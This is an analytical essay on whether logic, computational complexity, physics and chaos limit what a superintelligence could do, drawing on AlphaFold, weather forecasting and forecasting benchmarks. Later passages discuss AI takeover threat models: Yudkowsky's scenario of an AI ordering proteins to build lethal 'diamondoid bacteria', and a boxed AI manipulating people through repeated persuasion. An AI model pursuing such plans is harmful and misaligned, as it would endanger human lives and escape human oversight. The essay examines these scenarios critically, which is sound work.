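Chollet concedes that even smart individuals haven't reached the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these from external tools. That seems right for recall, since people can write things down, but much less right for speed. A mathematician can do arithmetic billions of times faster with a computer, but may still need an afternoon to decide what to calculate.

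Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, partly agrees with Chollet. A year earlier he had suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as judging from scarce data. In his example, talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but on where to have lunch Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person, and perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch.

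Smith's objection concerns what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain to others. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to produce fluent language, although nobody could write down the rules. If other parts of nature, such as turbulence or the behaviour of economies, follow similar patterns, a group of people with notebooks and ordinary software couldn't make up for the machine's larger working memory, because they could only share the pattern in pieces small enough to explain. Smith doesn't claim to know how common such patterns are.

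A limit on how efficiently a system turns experience into skill also doesn't limit its total skill. An engine can turn only so much of its fuel into motion, but you can still build a bigger engine or burn more fuel. Similarly, a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could become far more skilled by learning from a million times as much experience, if the experience is available. Some experience is easy to get, such as games of chess against itself, but the results of thirty-year studies of ageing are not. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't like height but calls the post as a whole "mostly wrong". Even if intelligence isn't a single quantity, people could still be very far from the best possible performance on most tasks.

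### Jagged capability profiles

A single score works fairly well for people because those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Machines need not follow this pattern. Legg and Hutter note that a program could get a respectable IQ score by combining a few tricks for common test questions, yet be nearly useless at anything else. An AI system that is far above people on some tasks and below them on others has a *jagged capability profile*. Smith points out that AI began taking on mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work. It has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem, while slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago.

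Comparing two systems with uneven abilities by a single score requires choosing how much weight to give each ability, such as proving theorems, writing software or running a laboratory.

| | Theorems | Software | Laboratory | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

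A is more intelligent under the first set of weights and B is more intelligent under the second, although neither has changed. If theorems and software count equally, B ranks higher when laboratory work makes up more than about 27 per cent of the total. Two reasonable opinions about the importance of laboratory work are enough to reverse the ranking here, whereas Leike and Hutter used an absurd environment to reverse one.

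An average can also mislead when a project needs all three skills. If the marks are chances of success and the project fails when any one part fails, A succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B about 32 per cent. Making A perfect at theorems and software would raise its average, but its chance of success would only reach 10 per cent. The two agents working together, each doing the parts it does best, would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. So a jagged system that usually fails alone can do well with a partner that is strong where it is weak, and the partner could be a person.

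Extending a trend line doesn't remove the difficulty of predicting specific capabilities. Genewein and colleagues say that the Legg-Hutter score would rise smoothly with more computation, given ideal algorithms, but that the capability profiles of actual systems, and their progress, may well be jagged. A forecast that AI will reach a given level by 2030 could therefore be right about the average and wrong about laboratory work, which may determine whether the system can cure a disease. Forecasters who want to predict a particular achievement from a level of intelligence have to say which tasks it requires and how well the system would do each of them.

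By definition, a superintelligence outperforms people at virtually every task, so it ranks above them under almost any sensible weighting of those tasks. But the definition sets only a minimum, so a superintelligence could be thousands of times better than people at finding proofs and only slightly better at predicting elections.

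## Limits from logic, computation and physics

Genewein and colleagues list the limits that bind any machine. The limits from logic, the theory of computation and physics are exact. The others are looser: experiments on organisms and economies run at their own pace, building takes time and materials, and every measurement contains some error. The exact limits look like the best starting point for first-principles prediction, because no invention will change them.

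### Logic

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, called the checker, existed. Someone could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way. The proof holds however intelligent the checker is, so a superintelligence could not solve this *halting problem* either.

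But the proof only rules out a checker that is right about every program. Anyone can see that a program that just prints "hello" will stop, and engineers already use software to prove that more complicated programs, such as printer drivers, will stop.

Kurt Gödel proved a closely related result, his incompleteness theorem, in 1931. If a set of axioms is free of contradictions, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. A superintelligence that reasoned from fixed axioms would run into such statements. Human mathematicians do too, and they have continued their work. The theorem gives no reason to think that a cure for ageing is impossible to work out.

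### Computation

Other problems have answers that a computer could find, but only after far too long. Complexity theorists sort problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. P contains problems, such as sorting a list, whose solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains problems, such as sudoku, for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

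The standard example is 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a puzzle about a row of on/off switches. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the whole row obeys the rule if at least one of the named switches is in its named position. The question is whether any setting obeys every rule. Testing one setting is easy, but 100 switches have about $10^{30}$ settings, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

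Most researchers suspect that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Michael Sipser, an MIT complexity theorist who spent years on the question, says "There's no road map" in Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Even a proof would show only that every fast method fails on some inputs (the *worst case*), not that anybody needs to solve those inputs.

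### Physics

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits but give no figures. The formulas are standard, so it is easy to estimate how far today's computers are from each limit.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value | Computers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | Energy needed to erase one bit | $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature | About 15 million times the minimum |
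| Bremermann's limit | Bits processed per second by a kilogram of matter | $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ | About $10^{16}$ |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits stored in a given space with a given energy | $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ for a kilogram in a ball of 10 cm radius | Under $10^{16}$ for a kilogram of solid-state drives |
| Speed of light | How fast signals travel | 300,000 km a second | Already a constraint on chip design |

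The energy comparison uses Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, which draws 700 watts and does about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and keeps one, so it erases at least 16 bits. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but still millions of times Landauer's minimum. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a *reversible* computer, which never erases any, could in principle use less energy than that minimum.

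Light travels 10 cm during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, which is why designers keep the parts of a chip close together. It takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, so copies of a superintelligence on opposite sides of the planet couldn't react to each other in less time than that. This delay is very long for a computer, but far shorter than the time any human organisation takes to react.

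The physical limits on computation are far above what today's machines achieve, which is a reason to doubt that computing will stop improving soon. But engineers may not be able to approach those limits. Bremermann's limit, for example, assumes a computer that uses all the energy contained in its mass, and nobody knows how to build one.

### Impossible methods and impossible results

If a machine tried to read an encrypted message by testing every possible 256-bit key, and erased just one bit per key at room temperature, the search would use as much energy as nearly three trillion Suns give off in their lifetimes. No ordinary computer will ever do this. But the limit applies only to this method, and a machine that found a flaw in the cipher or stole the key wouldn't have to test every key.

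Occasionally a theorem rules out a capability. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that if you combine a message with a random key of the same length, and use the key only once, the intercepted text reveals nothing except the message's length. Every message of that length fits the text equally well, so a superintelligence with only the text could only guess.

Genewein and colleagues use chess as an example. By the computer scientist John Tromp's estimate, the game has about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. A machine that examined $10^{21}$ positions a second would need about a million times the age of the universe to go through them. It might not need them all, since Jonathan Schaeffer's team examined only about one position in five million to prove in 2007 that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. If chess required the same fraction, the machine would still take three billion years.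 So a superintelligence is very unlikely to play provably perfect chess, but this hardly matters, because a program on a phone already beats every human player.

Genewein and colleagues conclude more generally that the limits hold exactly, but that predictions based on them may be "somewhat vacuous in practice", because approximate methods often do very well with a tiny fraction of the resources. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence couldn't do something useful has to show that it couldn't do it approximately either.

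### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In the 1990s computer scientists studied simplified versions of predicting the shape from the chain. In one, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and some of the beads repel water. The task is to fold the string so that as many water-repelling beads as possible touch. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that this task is NP-hard.

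Computers have become good at predicting protein shapes, which someone reasoning from that theorem might have thought impossible. In a 2020 blind test, teams predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 located a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

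AlphaFold's success does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible fold of every possible amino-acid chain. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins found in nature. Most of those fold by themselves within seconds or minutes, because a protein that couldn't fold would have been little use to the organism that made it, and so evolution removed most of the hard cases. AlphaFold was also trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

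AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it, and it usually gives one shape even when a protein switches between several. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Many human proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and when DeepMind published predictions for nearly every human protein in 2021, only 58 per cent of the amino acids had a confidently predicted position. A later version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but how a drug binds to its target doesn't show whether the drug is safe.

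### When approximation fails too

Some problems are hard to solve even approximately. In a 3-SAT puzzle where every rule involves three different switches, a rule fails only if all three are set wrong. If each switch is set by a coin toss, that happens one time in eight, so seven-eighths of the rules are satisfied on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which all the rules can be satisfied at once. Anyone arguing that computational hardness will limit a superintelligence needs results like this, but Genewein and colleagues say that theorists understand approximation much less well than exact solutions.

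They also suspect there may be no general way to fill the gap. Their argument starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. With fewer bits than that, you can only describe the string roughly, as a small picture file keeps the outlines and loses the detail. *Kolmogorov's structure function* measures how good the best rough description is at each length. A rough description here is a program that specifies a set of strings containing yours. For each limit on program length, the function gives the number of further bits you would need to pick your string out of the smallest such set.

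For a photograph, the number of missing bits falls quickly at first as the description gets longer, because a short description captures the sky and the horizon. For the first million digits of pi, it hardly falls until the description is long enough to calculate pi, and then it drops to zero. For a million random digits, each extra bit of description removes only one missing bit. Someone who didn't recognise pi couldn't tell its digits from the random ones, though only the digits of pi are predictable.

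Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi showed in 2004 that the function relating the length of a rough description of a string to the best accuracy it can reach can take almost any shape, and that no program can compute it in general. Genewein and colleagues infer that the only way to learn how good the rough descriptions get is to run all the programs, starting with the shortest. They think AI has the same problem, because predicting a string and compressing it require the same ability. For many tasks, the only way to find out how well a machine could do with given resources may be to build the method and test it.

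This result is only suggestive, for two reasons. The structure function measures description length and ignores running time, so applying the result to computing time is an analogy. The result also covers all strings at once, much as the halting problem covers all programs, so it doesn't rule out knowing the answer for particular tasks. For example, Håstad worked out the exact limit on approximating 3-SAT, and we can know without running every program that a fair coin is unpredictable.

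Genewein and colleagues claim only that it "may be" so, and their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They recommend measuring first and using theory to help. Their best example is *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to the performance of smaller AI models. These curves have often predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family, but they have failed in some settings.

### Limits that were only conjectures

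The limits set by the halting problem and the speed of light are settled, but many of the limits that computer scientists use in practice rest on conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems disproved one of the most important of these.

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. Roughly, every method has to try all the settings of some fixed share of the variables. Hundreds of results about other problems assumed ETH. On 16 October an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each found a disproof, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies had the proofs checked in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean-checked version of OpenAI's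 proof gives a slightly slower algorithm than the published paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, but the algorithm is still fast enough to refute ETH.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. Because both rules involve switch 2, you can't count the settings that satisfy each rule separately and multiply. The method therefore adds a variable, $T$, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, $(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3. The count then becomes $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the problem splits into two easy parts and the count is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The slope there is $-2$, so following the line back to $T = 0$ gives the true answer, 5. For large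 problems the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the proof is about limiting the computation needed to reconstruct it.

The new algorithms take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. The exponent is still close to $n$, but the number dividing it grows without limit, so the share of switches that the method has to try shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. Dias and Lima traced the constants in one of OpenAI's proofs and found that, for puzzles with a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement on trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing ones only at about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ switches, and proves that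 no algorithm in a class that includes it could do so below about $2^{6000}$. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so nobody could ever write down puzzles this large.

Most of the theory built on ETH needs only small repairs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with a weaker conjecture from 1990, that no method can reduce the exponent in the running time to a smaller power of the input's length, such as its 0.99th power. Where ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, the older conjecture still rules out $n^{0.49}$. P versus NP remains open. Impagliazzo told AFP that there would be "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

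Someone who listed ETH in September 2026 as a limit on what a superintelligence could compute would have been wrong within weeks, though not about any puzzle that people want to solve. Attempts to prove such limits have also gone wrong. In 2025 a journal published a supposed proof that solving SAT, the general version of the problem, requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

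Encryption depends directly on unproven conjectures that certain problems are hard to solve, because a nearly correct key is useless to an attacker. Several new schemes, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these schemes means finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which seems to be very hard without the key. Some schemes use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes the keys shorter but may also help attackers. Nobody has proved that schemes using either structured or unstructured lattices are hard to break.

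### Whether a machine can know its own limits

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with the unpredictability of chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, a predictor with imperfect measurements is reliable only up to some point in the future, its *prediction horizon*. Ganguly argues that no machine can work out its own horizon in every environment. To be certain of its horizon, the machine would have to confirm that its predictions stay accurate from every starting state and at every moment until then, a task Ganguly connects to the halting problem. If the machine models itself as part of the world, it would also have to prove things about its own reasoning, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency.

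Ganguly gives a proof sketch, writing that the prediction task "relates to the halting problem" without working out the connection, and claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos. Ganguly also suggests that long chains of reasoning in language models may go wrong for similar reasons, but calls this illustrative.

Even if the proof can be completed, it would matter little in practice, because it rules out only a guarantee that covers every environment. Weather forecasters have no such guarantee either, but they know roughly how many days ahead their forecasts are useful because they compare past forecasts with the weather that followed. Ganguly's paper also gives a formula that estimates the prediction horizon from the precision of the measurements, the error you can tolerate and the speed at which errors grow. A superintelligence could use the formula or keep a record of its forecasts,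 as people do. In a completely new situation it would have no record to check and might badly misjudge how far ahead it could predict, but a machine that Gödel's theorem didn't apply to would have the same problem.

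## Chaos, simulation and the forecasting of events

Errors grow so fast in a chaotic system, such as a pinball machine, that even a perfect reasoner can predict only as far ahead as its measurements allow. A superintelligence might build better instruments, but they would extend its predictions only a little.

### Twelve bounces

In an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger models a pinball machine as three round discs arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 cm. The ball changes direction only when it hits a disc.

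Suppose you know the ball's path to within a tiny distance $d$. The discs are curved, so a ball that arrives $d$ further to one side meets a surface whose tilt differs by at least $d/R$. A bounce doubles that difference, so the two possible paths leave the disc at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other. By the time the ball reaches the next disc, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart. Here $2L/R$ is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at $d_0$, then after $N$ bounces it is

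$$d_N \geq 5^N d_0$$

An error of $10^{-10}$ metres, the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

Someone who can place the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. The error grows about fivefold with each bounce, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about four more, since $5^4$ is 625. Atomic precision, which is ten million times finer than a millimetre, would add ten. Reasoning doesn't help, because the rules are already simple enough to work out the path with a ruler and compass.

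Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that the more precisely you fix the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. This limit seems too strict. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow predicting a little over 20 bounces, which would still take only a second or two. But heat makes the atoms in the ball and the discs jiggle, which would probably spoil the prediction sooner.

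### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of day-by-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report of errors doubling every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz added a deeper reason, now known as the butterfly effect. Errors in small features of the weather, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones.

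This makes better measurement even less useful than it is in pinball. Suppose, for illustration, that errors the size of a large storm take eight days to ruin a forecast, errors half that size take four days to grow as big as the storm, errors a quarter of the size take two days to double, and so on. Measuring ever smaller features then extends the forecast to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … days, which never exceeds 16. Another team estimated in 2019 that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

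Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for about 27 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather, and Vonich and Hakim claim only that such states exist.

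It is also unclear whether Vonich and Hakim found the true state of the atmosphere. Their adjusted starting states may instead compensate for faults in the model they used, just as adjusting the launch in a slightly faulty pinball simulator could make the simulated ball follow a film of a real game without matching the real launch. When they gave these states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 per cent at best.

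Their follow-up makes the second explanation look more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, nearly as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. When they allowed only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the reduction in GraphCast's error from adjusting the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They now say they are less sure what the 30-day result means, because of the risk of fitting the quirks of particular stretches of weather.

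In physics simulations of the weather, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two (the butterfly effect), but in AI weather models they grow slowly, at the same rate however small they are. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. They found that the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

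One AI model trained to run the weather backwards could reconstruct the past with some skill for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. AI models seem to learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one, which improves their forecasts of large weather systems but makes the models poor evidence that the two-week limit is wrong. The question is unsettled, but Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists thought, in which case the models' lack of a butterfly effect is not a defect.

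Arguments from first principles were also too pessimistic about AI forecasting. By one estimate, forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about $10^{30}$ years of data, but today's AI models train on about 40 years. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. The estimate set a limit on that one method, much as the theorem about folding beads did for proteins.

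### Better forecasts inside the limit

AI has greatly improved forecasts of the next few days. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). One storm is weak evidence, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, compared forecasts for the whole 2025 Atlantic season and found that DeepMind's model beat all the other computer models on both path and strength (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

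*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested two DeepMind models and found that they tracked most storms better than the leading physics-based system but underestimated wind speeds. A Hurricane Center official told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so forecasters blend several (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

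Beyond two weeks, the most promising approach is to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore the detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to do this in *S2S-JEPA*, and at five to six weeks ahead it beat the best physics-based system on several measures. A farmer can use a forecast of a dry month without knowing which days it will rain.

Since 2020, three-day hurricane forecasts have improved more than a meteorologist who assumed that chaos left little to gain would have expected, but AI still cannot forecast the rain on a particular day next month.

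### The cost of simulating matter

Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons in ordinary matter, since 1926. In principle, a superintelligence could use it to design new materials, drugs or tiny machines without a laboratory, but the amount of calculation makes this difficult.

To solve the equation directly, a computer has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If you divide a box into ten positions along each side, one electron can be in any of 1,000 positions. Two electrons have a million possible arrangements. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons and $10^{84}$ possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

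Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a popular, fast one grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate one grows with the fourth power. Suppose that, on a small supercomputer, the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
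| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower, more accurate method makes mistakes. Physicists want to calculate, for example, a material's *band gap*, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, which determines the colour of an LED. The faster method often gets it wrong by a factor of two, and the slower one can still be 8 per cent out for diamond, one of the simplest crystals. These calculations also describe a pure crystal, so predicting the band gap of a particular lump requires first measuring its impurities.

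Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which such calculations would matter a great deal. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. These spread through the air, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once.

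*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), examines the research behind this proposed weapon. titotal had help from Philip Moriarty, a nanoscience researcher at the University of Nottingham. The weapon would depend on *mechanosynthesis*, building structures by pushing individual atoms into place. Researchers have moved single atoms this way, but nobody has built anything like a diamondoid machine. titotal doubts that an AI could invent one quickly, and presents this as a judgement on one proposed weapon, not on AI risk as a whole.

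For the plan to work without trial and error, the AI would have to predict how the protein factory behaves, how the machines it builds behave, and what those machines do inside billions of different bodies. A plan with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working first time, succeeds only about a third of the time. Three attempts at each step would raise that to 96 per cent, but the AI would then need a laboratory, money and time, and people might notice.

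The best reply is that an engineer doesn't have to predict everything. A bridge designer uses standard steel beams because their behaviour is easy to calculate, so it doesn't matter that a driftwood bridge would be hard to analyse. An AI could similarly ignore molecules it couldn't model and look for one design that it could. AlphaFold showed that a program can learn to predict the shapes of natural proteins without solving the Schrödinger equation, and living cells prove that self-copying molecular machines are possible.

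I think this reply refutes the claim that the computation needed for exact simulation rules out such technology. It doesn't show that any design is both easy to predict and able to do the job. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, meaning that the superintelligence would probably find something better, but the scenario is a lower bound only if it would work.

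### Forecasting world events

Human experts are often poor at predicting politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts over two decades and found that the average expert did little better than simple rules such as "nothing will change". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the field has regular patterns and the expert has had plenty of feedback on past judgements. Unlike chess players, people who predict wars have little of either.

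Some people forecast events much better than the experts do. Tetlock and colleagues ran forecasting tournaments and called the best performers *superforecasters*. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Before these tournaments, someone might have mistaken the ordinary forecasters' limit for a limit on how far ahead events can be predicted at all.

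Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It uses *Brier scores*, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

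The Forecasting Research Institute's older report *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best AI model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the answers of several language models. That September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants.

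The ForecastBench comparison has problems. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the questions need little judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current betting price on some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore do very well on those questions by copying the price.

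AI systems probably now match the best human forecasters, but nobody has shown that they are meaningfully better. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams using simple software, though ForecastBench has not tested AI against such teams.

If people already forecast almost as well as is possible, AI should soon stop improving at forecasting. Scores alone can't show how close people are to the limit, because nobody knows the best possible forecast for a war or an election. Even a perfect forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.21 on events whose best possible forecast is 70 per cent. Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study, points out that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film takings. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have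 Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep matches unpredictable, so even a large advance there looks small. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

AI has advantages in forecasting that don't depend on deeper insight. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an AI system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Developers can also test a system on past events using only the information available at the time, then improve it and test it again. This gives the system feedback that human political experts lack, but it can't make politics more regular.

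### Steering instead of predicting

The argument that chaos would make a superintelligence weak may prove too much, because people live among the same chaotic systems and still build cities and win wars. They succeed partly by avoiding plans that depend on unpredictable details. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. A city can evacuate a stretch of coast without knowing exactly where a hurricane will land.

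An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Planning 12 bounces in advance takes atomic precision. If you could nudge the ball after every bounce, you would only need to control its position to within about 4 mm, a tolerance 40 million times larger, because the error would grow to no more than about 2 cm before you corrected it again. Sometimes an agent can remove the instability itself. For example, a pendulum will stand upright without monitoring if you shake its pivot up and down fast enough.

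Correction only works if you can observe the system often enough and push it hard enough, and people can't push the weather hard enough to control it. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would let people control the atmosphere wherever it was too unstable to predict. A tiny push can eventually move a hurricane, but to choose the right push three weeks early, you would have to predict its effects three weeks ahead. A push made three days early has predictable effects, but it has to be far larger. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, provided they adjust what they do every day.

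The same page describes a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and this starts a chain of events that ends with the AI's factories being built. This plan can't work, because it has many unpredictable steps and the AI can't correct any of them. An AI that talks to you every day is in a much better position. AI Impacts argues that even a perfect copy of your brain would stop matching your behaviour within about a second, because some neural activity is chaotic. But a persuasive person doesn't need a copy of your brain, because they can try an argument, watch your face and try another.

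Choosing a plan also requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely victory is if the army crosses the river. A general who always attacks when the enemy is weak can't learn this just by counting past victories. AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute think AI has improved since but is still behind the top superforecasters. An AI that is excellent at predicting elections may therefore be less good at working out how to win one.

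The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive ability than mayors and chief executives, and suggest that people using specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult and people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

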